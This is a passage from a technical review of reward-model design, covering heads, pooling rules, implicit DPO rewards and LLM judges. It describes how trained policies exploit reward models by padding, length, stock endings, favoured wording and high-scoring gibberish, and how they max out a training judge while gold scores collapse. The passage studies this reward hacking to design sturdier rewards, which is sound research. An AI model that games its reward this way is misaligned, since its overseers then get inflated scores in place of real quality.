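| 0 (ordinary loss) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline gain of more than 5% on complex tasks comes from the hard comparisons. Overall accuracy didn't change, because the model lost about as much on easy comparisons as it gained on hard ones. That trade may still be worthwhile, since RM-Bench reports that accuracy on hard comparisons correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy ones barely correlates with it.

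With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the clearest difference between policies trained with BSR and those trained without it was response length. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to judge responses and corrects for the advantage of long ones. On this benchmark, the starting policy won 2.6% of comparisons with an average response length of 2,247. Training against the ordinary reward model raised the win rate to 8.4% and left the length at 2,180. With BSR at $\lambda = 0.001$, the win rate was 9.0% and the length 1,337, about 40% shorter than either. The "7% increase in win rate" in the paper's abstract is relative to the ordinary reward model's result and amounts to 0.6 percentage points.

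### Adding layers to the head

A builder could instead give the head a hidden layer, which can let the score level off as a feature increases. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, compared three heads on a language model with 551 million parameters. The heads learned to score candidate answers, and the tests measured how often the highest-scoring answer was right. These are the results with a loss close to Bradley-Terry:

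| Head | Parameters | Language understanding | Common sense | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,536 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 54.1 |
| One extra layer | 2.4 million | 73.9 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Larger block, as in the backbone | 19 million | 74.0 | 58.3 | 56.0 |

No head scored highest on all three. With the other loss they tried, the largest head did, but it beat the linear head by at most about 1 point despite having 12,000 times as many parameters.

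The likely reason is that they trained the backbone too. Training can shape the backbone's hidden states so that a weighted sum of them is enough, and a more elaborate head then adds little. In another experiment, they froze the trained backbone and fitted a new head for each group of tasks, which improved the scores by at most about 0.3 points.

Training only the largest head on a frozen 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model gave mixed results. On reading comprehension, the head scored 53.3, while choosing answers by the model's own probabilities scored 67.5. On language understanding, the head scored 62.4, compared with 53.9 for the probabilities. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that the frozen hidden states lacked the features needed for long passages. Missing features may also explain why the *OR Else* head did poorly on a frozen backbone despite its hidden layer.

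Both larger heads apply tanh, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, before taking the final weighted sum. The score therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute weights, and an extreme value of one feature can't outweigh all the others. This might stop a policy from raising its score indefinitely by exploiting a single quirk. But responses that score near the limit are not necessarily good, and best-of-n could still select a bad response that scores just above a good one. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović did not train a policy against their heads, so it is unknown whether the limit reduces exploitation. A linear head is a reasonable default for a trained backbone, mainly because the extra layers have shown little benefit.

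### Doing without a head

A language model can also supply a reward with no added head. The two kinds of score are

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = w \cdot h_{x,y}, \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The explicit reward comes from a linear head. The implicit reward measures how much more probable the response is under the trained model $\pi$ than under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before training. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of this reward. Using the implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

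Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, wanted to know why implicit reward models tend to be less accurate, even with the same backbone, data and loss. Their answer begins with the effect of one training example on the score of another response. With a frozen backbone, the explicit score of a new response $\bar y$ changes in proportion to

$$h_{\bar y} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}).$$

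The new response's score rises if its hidden state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Hidden states reflect meaning, so a rewording of the chosen response should score higher too. The corresponding expression for the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses, and each comparison has a coefficient that can turn negative when the tokens differ. A rewording may therefore lose reward.

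One-word answers show how this happens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" 0.3, and "Sure" and "Nope" 0.1 each. Training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so they become 0.81, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are 0.49 for "Yes", −1.51 for "No", and −0.51 for both "Sure" and "Nope". The model has not learned whether "Sure" or "Nope" means agreement, and it scores "Sure" far below "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, with a frozen backbone and one-token training responses, an implicit reward model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, however long training lasts. An explicit model can rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden states separate the two meanings.

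In their experiment with longer responses, the researchers trained the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses, which expressed agreement, and four rejected ones, which expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%, which means they nearly always preferred the response with the wrong meaning.

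The gap was smaller on realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six backbones with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
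| Mathematics | Solutions worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Models with explicit heads generalized better than implicit models to new wording, but not to new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The explicit models' scores were further apart relative to their overall spread, which should help a policy learn faster.

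Some researchers had blamed the gap on the implicit model having to raise the probability of good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Each solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route. Having to generate responses therefore does not explain why implicit models are inaccurate.

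These results all concern accuracy, and Razin and colleagues did not optimize a separate policy against either kind of model. Still, the results suggest that a policy could exploit an implicit reward model by repeating favoured wording without the meaning that made it good.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

With DPO, the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so the policy has no separate proxy score to exploit, but its quality can still peak and then fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$, which controls how far the model moves from the starting policy. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with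 those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, the best summaries came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. (The $\beta$ in this formula is a fitted coefficient, not the scale of the implicit reward.)

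The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest model overoptimized least. Rafailov and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each model's implicit reward from response length. Length explained much more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, and it explained more when the training settings kept the policy close to its starting point. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies on simple features first. This fits the NVIDIA result that smaller explicit reward models respond more to style, although here the policy grew along with the reward model.

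DPO with a length correction still overoptimized, possibly more severely than without it. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relationship with the win rate, so it did not help to identify good policies.

Rafailov and colleagues think this happens because comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two annotators, one who prefers A to B and one who prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that divides its probability evenly between A and B achieves this, but so does one that puts almost all of it on C, which nobody has judged. An explicit reward model can also overrate C, but this affects the policy only if optimization finds C. With DPO, an error in the implicit reward is already a change in the policy.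 In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. DPO's loss, like the ordinary reward-model loss, keeps falling as the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, while IPO's loss targets a fixed gap and penalizes overshooting it. Together with the results on hidden-state norms, this suggests that the pressure to keep widening gaps contributes to overoptimization with both explicit and implicit rewards.

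### Separate heads for length and quality

If a builder already knows which unwanted feature a policy will exploit, a second head can separate that feature from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts two linear heads on the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their scores is trained to predict people's choices, and then only the quality score is used to train the policy.

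The two heads would have no reason to divide the work in this way without further pressure, so ODIN adds two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \bigl|\rho(r_Q, L)\bigr| - \rho(r_L, L), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \bigl|w_Q \cdot w_L\bigr|$$

$r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the quality and length scores, $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weights of the two heads, $L$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The length loss drives the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length score and length towards one. The orthogonality loss makes the heads use perpendicular directions of the hidden state. Setting $w_Q$ to zero would satisfy both losses trivially, so the method also fixes the norms of the weights.

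Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 22,065 comparisons. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response chosen | Accuracy, shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
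| Two heads, both losses | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than 1 point. But the last two columns imply that the quality head still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for a single head and 66% for the human choices. This is possible because the length loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, whereas each pair compares responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also favour some responses to a prompt over others, so a policy could still raise its score somewhat by writing more. Part of the remaining preference may be legitimate, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

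Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning method, and compared the best ones at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, GPT-4 rated the policies trained with *ODIN* above those trained with the one-head model, even though the one-head runs had more tuning and could use length penalties and a cap on the reward. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN responses when comparing policies with similar average lengths. Comparing at similar lengths matters because a judge that likes long answers could otherwise reward the exploitation that ODIN is meant to prevent.

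ODIN protects only against a feature that the builder has identified and can measure. Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, but there is no similar count for flattery or false confidence. Those features remain in the quality score to the extent that they predict people's choices independently of length. Chen and colleagues left other kinds of exploitation to future work, and the length-corrected DPO runs suggest that a policy can overoptimize in other ways once length is no longer rewarded.

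### Many labelled scores and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that keeps all of its partial scores. Each score has its own labelled objective, whereas the members of an ensemble all predict overall quality. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, describes the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone. In this version, a linear layer turns the final hidden state into 19 scores. A second network, the gate, reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to one. A fixed matrix then corrects the weighted combination for bias to give a single reward.

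Training takes little compute because the backbone stays frozen. The developers stored its hidden states and fitted the 19 scores by linear regression on an ordinary CPU. They then trained the gate, a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, on a single GPU. Regression also avoids a weakness of the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens. With regression, each score has a target rating, so predicting above the target increases the loss.

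The gate makes ArmoRM look far more complex than a linear head, but for any one prompt it isn't. Leaving aside the bias correction, which is also linear, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,(w_k \cdot h_{x,y}) = \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,w_k\Bigr)\cdot h_{x,y},$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the weight of objective $k$ and $w_k$ is its direction in the linear layer. The expression in the large brackets is a single direction that depends only on the prompt. As *reward-lens* notes, this direction varies from prompt to prompt, so no single vector can stand for the whole model.

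The gate therefore lets the reward model weight qualities differently for different requests, and a policy can't change those weights through its response. But for any given prompt the head is still linear, so the score has no ceiling and a gain in one objective offsets a loss in another at a constant rate. Suppose the only objectives were correctness, with a weight of 0.7, and politeness, with a weight of 0.3. A response that lost one point of correctness and gained three of politeness would score 0.2 higher. If politeness is easier to produce, optimization will tend to favor such responses.

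A developer who logs all 19 scores during policy training could at least see such a trade, with one objective rising while another falls, which a single score would hide. This works only if the score labelled "correctness" really measures correctness, which the label alone can't guarantee.

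## Choosing which tokens the score is read from

The head computes the score from a single vector. The pooling rule that produces this vector determines how directly each part of a response affects the score, and so may determine which parts a policy learns to exploit.

### Five pooling rules

Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be the hidden states of the tokens in a response, and $h_{T+1}$ the hidden state of the special token that marks the end. Each rule gives the head a different vector $z$:

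| Rule | Vector |
|---|---|
| Last token | $z = h_T$ |
| End of sequence | $z = h_{T+1}$ |
| Mean | $z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$ |
| Max | $z_j = \max_t h_{t,j}$ for every position $j$ in the vector |
| Attention | $z = \sum_t \beta_t h_t$, with $\beta_t = e^{a \cdot h_t} / \sum_s e^{a \cdot h_s}$ |

In the last row, $a$ is a list of weights learned in training, and the $\beta_t$ sum to one. Many builders count the end marker as the last token, which makes the first two rules the same.

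With a linear head, averaging the hidden states is equivalent to averaging scores:

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w \cdot h_t$$

Mean pooling therefore scores every token and takes the average. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the same token scores.

### One bad sentence in a long answer

Suppose an answer has $n$ equally long sentences, one of which contains an invented statistic, and that tokens in that sentence score −4 while tokens in the other sentences score 1. Mean pooling gives the answer a score of $1 - 5/n$, compared with 1 for a flawless answer, so the penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer.

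The last token can do better because attention inside the backbone lets each token's hidden state take in a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens. For simplicity, we can treat each of the response's $n$ sentences as one token and the last token's score as the attention-weighted average of the sentence scores. If the backbone has learned to give an attention score of 4 to unsupported figures and 0 to everything else, the bad sentence gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + n - 1)$.

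| Sentences | Score, mean | Score, last token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −3.29 |
| 40 | 0.88 | −1.92 |
| 160 | 0.97 | −0.28 |

In the longest answer, the invented statistic barely lowers the mean, while the last-token score is still 1.28 below that of a flawless answer. Attention also dilutes the error, but more slowly than averaging does. If the backbone had not learned to pick out unsupported figures, every sentence would get a weight of $1/n$ and the two columns would be identical.

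The example somewhat exaggerates the weakness of averaging, because in a real backbone the tokens after a bad sentence can also draw on it, which may lower their scores. But in a model with causal attention, a token's hidden state can't reflect anything that comes later. If an answer about medication is sensible until its final line recommends a dangerous dose, nearly all the hidden states in the average are unaffected by the mistake. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses the last token to select training examples for language models because only that position can draw on the whole text, although averaging gave similar results for that task.

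Reading the score from the last token also has a disadvantage, because pretraining teaches the backbone to use each hidden state to predict the next token, which may have little to do with the quality of the text so far. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. In one test, averaging the hidden states of each step's tokens found the right step 39% of the time, compared with 29% for using only the step's last token. Training a reward model's backbone could remove this disadvantage, since the loss then trains the backbone to collect information about quality at whichever position the head reads.

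### What each rule might offer an optimizer

The weaknesses below are inferred from how the pooling rules work, not from experiments that optimized policies against reward models differing only in pooling.

With last-token pooling, the score is computed from one hidden state, and the closing words are the most recent input to it. If the answers people chose often ended with a tidy conclusion, a policy could learn to add one to weak answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a policy trained to write nonsense that a Llama-based reward model scored highly, and removing the final stretch of that nonsense lowered its score sharply. The full 2,048 tokens scored above 30 on average, compared with about 7 when the text was cut off at 1,792 tokens and 17.5 for answers from GPT-5. The difference could come from the ending or from the total length, and the experiment didn't vary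 the pooling rule.

Mean pooling could reward padding. In the example above, adding 30 sound but unnecessary sentences to the 10-sentence answer raises its score from 0.50 to 0.88 without correcting the error. This works only if the padding scores above the answer's current average, so a flawless answer gains nothing and dull filler lowers the score. Repeating sentences might be enough to raise the score, because averaging would not penalize repetition if the repeats scored as well as the originals. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows one illustrative text from PPO training in which a reward model that scores individual tokens still gave high scores to tokens in repeated sentences, while a model that scores whole segments gave the repeats low scores.

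Including the prompt in the average creates another incentive to write longer responses. Suppose each token in a 100-token prompt scores 0 and each response token scores 1. A 100-token response then gets 0.50, while a 300-token response of the same quality gets 0.75 because the prompt makes up a smaller share of the average. Averaging over only the response tokens avoids this. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), which compares the mean and the last token as representations of text, leaves out the prompt by default.

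Max pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the response. One impressive sentence could raise a favourable feature, and nothing written afterwards would lower it. In attention pooling, the weights must sum to one, so giving more weight to other text leaves less for the error. If the other 39 sentences in the 40-sentence answer also had attention scores of 4, the bad sentence's weight would fall from 58% to 2.5%. Drawing attention away from an error could also work against last-token pooling, which relies on attention inside the backbone.

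### Tests of accuracy

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of four pooling rules: the last token of the text, the end-of-sequence token, the mean and the max. Cheng and colleagues trained reward models on LLaMA-7B with about 90,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, changing only the pooling rule. The last token of the text gave the highest accuracy throughout training, the end-of-sequence token was clearly worse, and max pooling was the worst.

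The end-of-sequence token comes right after the last token and can draw on the same text, so access to the whole response isn't enough to make a token a good place to read the score. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the end-of-sequence token gave poor results because LLaMA's pretraining never included it and there were too few comparisons for the model to learn to use it. If so, the result may not apply to a backbone that has already learned to use an end marker.

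Later results are less clear. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 human comparisons using three backbones. It compared reading the score from the last token, reading it from the mean, and using the paper's own design, also called AdaJudge, which combines several rules. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, on its hard comparisons alone, and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

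| Backbone | Pooling | RM-Bench | Hard comparisons | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Last token | 58.0% | 34.7% | 55.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Mean | 54.7% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | AdaJudge | 59.8% | 21.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Last token | 67.6% | 35.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mean | 69.4% | 41.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AdaJudge | 70.8% | 43.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Last token | 67.3% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
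| Qwen3-8B | Mean | 67.3% | 43.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdaJudge | 71.1% | 43.0% | 66.0% |

On the hard comparisons, the mean beat the last token by 6 to 9 points with the Qwen backbones and lost by 5 points with Phi. The mean included the prompt tokens, so averaging over the response alone might give different results.

AdaJudge first passes the backbone's hidden states through two or three small extra layers. It then applies last-token, mean and attention pooling in parallel and sends each resulting vector to its own head. A small network called a router sets the weights for combining the three scores. AdaJudge has the best overall accuracy with every backbone, but with Phi it does far worse than either simple rule on the hard comparisons. RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard comparisons is the best guide to the quality of the resulting policy.

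The improvement depends on both the additional layers and the combination of rules. On Qwen3-4B, a version that combined the rules but left out the additional layers scored 69.8% on RM-Bench and 62.6% on JudgeBench. Versions that kept the layers but used a single rule scored 67.4% and 64.3% with the mean, and 69.5% and 65.1% with attention pooling. None of these versions matched the full design on either benchmark.

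Miao and colleagues argue that different tasks need different rules, and that the last token should suit mathematics, where the final answer matters most, while the mean should suit safety, where a violation could be anywhere. Their results don't consistently support this. On Qwen3-4B with the additional layers, the last token did better on safety (84.7% against 77.0%) and the mean on mathematics (68.0% against 65.0%). The router gave the last token a fairly small weight on every kind of task.

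The router might also create a new weakness. AdaJudge's router uses both the prompt and the response to set its weights, whereas ArmoRM's gate uses only the prompt. A policy could in principle learn to write text that shifts weight towards whichever head scores it too highly. Miao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so they did not test for this.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, compared pooling rules in a reward model that judges answers about images and videos. The model reads up to four candidate answers in one pass and scores each from the hidden state of its last token. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was effectively tied, at 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with mean pooling. Combining each answer's first and last hidden states gave 62.7–63.4%, which is unsurprising because the first hidden state contains almost nothing about the answer that follows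 it. They also trained policies with GRPO, but those experiments compared joint scoring with scoring one answer at a time, not pooling rules.

### Tests that select or train on the score

The two rules differed much more when Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, used them to select responses. Their reward model places a small linear classifier on each layer of Llama2-7B and combines the results into a safety score. They used the score for best-of-n on four sets of prompts and had two safety models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, count the unsafe responses. Each cell gives the Llama Guard 2 figure first:

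| Prompts | No selection | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming | 32.5% / 56.6% | 18.7% / 35.7% | 31.6% / 59.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9% / 22.2% | 22.1% / 13.4% | 21.5% / 16.7% |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2% / 68.3% | 17.7% / 43.4% | 43.4% / 77.3% |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 16.4% / 65.9% | 9.5% / 42.3% | 13.2% / 53.5% |

Reading the score from the last token gave safer responses than using the mean in seven of the eight comparisons. In three, choosing responses that scored higher with the mean made the output less safe than not selecting at all. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information.

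This is the most direct evidence that pooling affects what happens when a system selects by the score. But Deng and colleagues don't give the value of $n$ for this comparison, and results at a single $n$ can't show whether safety rose and then fell as $n$ increased. The averaged score may have been a bad measure of safety from the start. The classifiers also used hidden states from a language model that had not been trained as a reward model. Training the backbone together with a mean-pooled head could narrow the gap.

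Pooling also mattered in reinforcement learning with a different kind of reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, trained policies without a separate reward model. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and an algorithm finds a central point among their hidden states, giving outliers less weight. Solutions closer to that point earn more reward. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems:

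| Policy | Last token | Mean | Weighted mean of key tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.3% | 58.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.9% | 71.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3% | 79.5% | 78.1% |

The key tokens included mathematical operators and words such as "therefore", so emphasizing the visible signs of reasoning was worse than treating all tokens equally. These policies were trained on the rewards, but the reward measures agreement among solutions rather than predicted human preference. Zhang and colleagues report only final accuracy, so we can't tell whether any policy's accuracy had peaked earlier in training.

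A compromise is to read the score at the end of every sentence. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, define a sentence's reward as the change in score that it causes and combine these changes with learned weights:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the score after sentence $i$, and $s_0$ is the score of the prompt alone. If all the weights equal $w$, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving $w(s_n - s_0)$. Since $s_0$ is the same for every response to a prompt, this ranks responses exactly as the final score does. The method therefore differs from last-token pooling only because the weights vary.

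In best-of-32, the sentence-level model did more than 5% better than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. A policy trained against it won 58.5% of comparisons with a policy trained against the ordinary model, but only 51.4% after a correction for length. Much of the apparent advantage in reinforcement learning may therefore have come from longer answers. Some of it also came from rewarding the policy sentence by sentence, which worked better than giving it the same reward model's combined score at the end. A version that simply averaged the scores at the sentence ends did worse than the ordinary model.

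### The missing curve

A literature search found no overoptimization curve that varies pooling alone. A researcher could produce one with the gold-model procedure by training the whole proxy network separately for each pooling rule, with the same backbone, data and head shape. The researcher could also test the suspected weaknesses by recording the length and closing sentences of the selected responses, since exploiting the mean should produce padding and exploiting the last token should produce stock endings.

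Until someone runs that experiment, the last token is the safer default for a backbone with causal attention. Neither rule is consistently more accurate in tests, but the last token did better in the direct comparisons that used the score to select responses or train a policy. A builder who prefers the mean should at least exclude the prompt from it and run a best-of-n test before training a policy.

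## Using a language model as the judge

Heads and pooling rules matter only if the builder replaces the backbone's output layer. The builder can instead keep the language model whole, give it the prompt, the response and grading instructions, and take the reward from its answer. Such judges are also called generative reward models, as in *Generative Reward Models* (2024), an early paper on the idea.

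### From an answer to a reward

The simplest method would be to ask for a score from 0 to 9 and use the digit that the judge writes. Many responses to the same prompt would then tie, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of equal scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead use the expected score, which draws on the judge's probabilities for all ten digits:

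$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose the judge gives one response a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and another a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6. The most likely digit is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.3 and 6.7.

A judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution's final answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, takes the reward from the log-odds of "Yes" against "No":

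$$G = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}) = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the last token before the answer, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the weights the language model uses to compute the two logits. If "Yes" is three times as probable as "No", $G$ is 1.1. Wang then maps $G$ to a value between 0 and 1 with $\sigma(aG + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to answers that the policies wrote before training.

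The last expression for $G$ has the same form as a linear head, so a judge that answers immediately compresses a response into one number much as an ordinary reward model does. The differences are that the direction comes from the language model's own training and the hidden state also reflects the grading instructions.

Other judges compare two responses and pick the better one. With GRPO, a response's reward can then be the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. A group of eight needs at least 28 comparisons instead of eight separate scores, and Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long.

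### What written reasoning adds

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis, called a trace, before it gives its score. The score then depends on the trace $z$ as well as on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k \mid x, y, z)$$

The judge can work in steps because it can read the reasoning it has already written. For example, it can list what the user asked for, check each item and then decide on a score. *Think-RM* (2025) describes judges that reason in writing as more robust than ordinary reward models to scarce data and unfamiliar inputs, because they can use what the language model already knows. If so, they should be harder to exploit, since Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to unfamiliar responses.

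Reasoning also adds noise to the reward, because the judge can give the same response different scores from different traces. Averaging several verdicts reduces the noise but multiplies the computing. Even with one trace per response, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run the judge and another 32 to train the policy, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours.

### Training policies against both kinds of judge

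Liu and colleagues tested the two kinds of judge with a version of the gold-model procedure. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict these scores without reasoning.

They trained reasoning judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first was distillation, in which the judge learned to reproduce the gold judge's traces as well as its scores. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward of

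$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

for predicting a score of $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$. A prediction that is off by 3 points earns 0.89. The second stage mainly taught the judges to stop producing malformed output.

They then used GRPO to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges. Judges that didn't reason failed at every size. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In a test with the 14-billion-parameter judge, a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tried.

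Policies trained against the judges with distilled reasoning and 4 or 8 billion parameters again approached the training judge's maximum score, but this time their gold scores rose too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher than with its counterpart without reasoning, but still fell afterwards.

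Liu and colleagues varied the judges in several ways to find out which design choices mattered. For each distilled judge, the table includes the reasoning effort of the gold judge that produced its training traces. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on held-out responses, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
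|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stays low or falls |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Worst of the three efforts |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
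| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's traces, also wrote out their reasoning. Policies exploited them much as they exploited judges without reasoning, so writing a trace does not by itself prevent exploitation. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out distillation lowered agreement by less than 1 point but reversed the outcome of policy training.

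For each prompt, the gold judge wrote a rubric listing grading criteria. The rubrics gave a non-reasoning judge some of the gold judge's reasoning in advance and raised its agreement with the gold judge slightly above that of the best reasoning judge, but policies still exploited that non-reasoning judge.

To test the effect of reasoning effort, Liu and colleagues ran the gold judge at three effort settings and distilled a separate judge from each. The reasoning traces averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. More effort led to higher gold scores, although the low-effort judge was also trained on about a quarter fewer examples. Agreement with the gold judge alone could not have predicted these results, since the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with it more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

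*CE-RM* (2026) partly attributes the gap between judges' benchmark scores and their value in training to the widespread use of pairwise comparison. But the judges in the table show the same gap even though they score one response at a time. When Liu and colleagues also trained pairwise judges, again only the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a high gold score.

### Why the rising gold scores are not evidence of robustness

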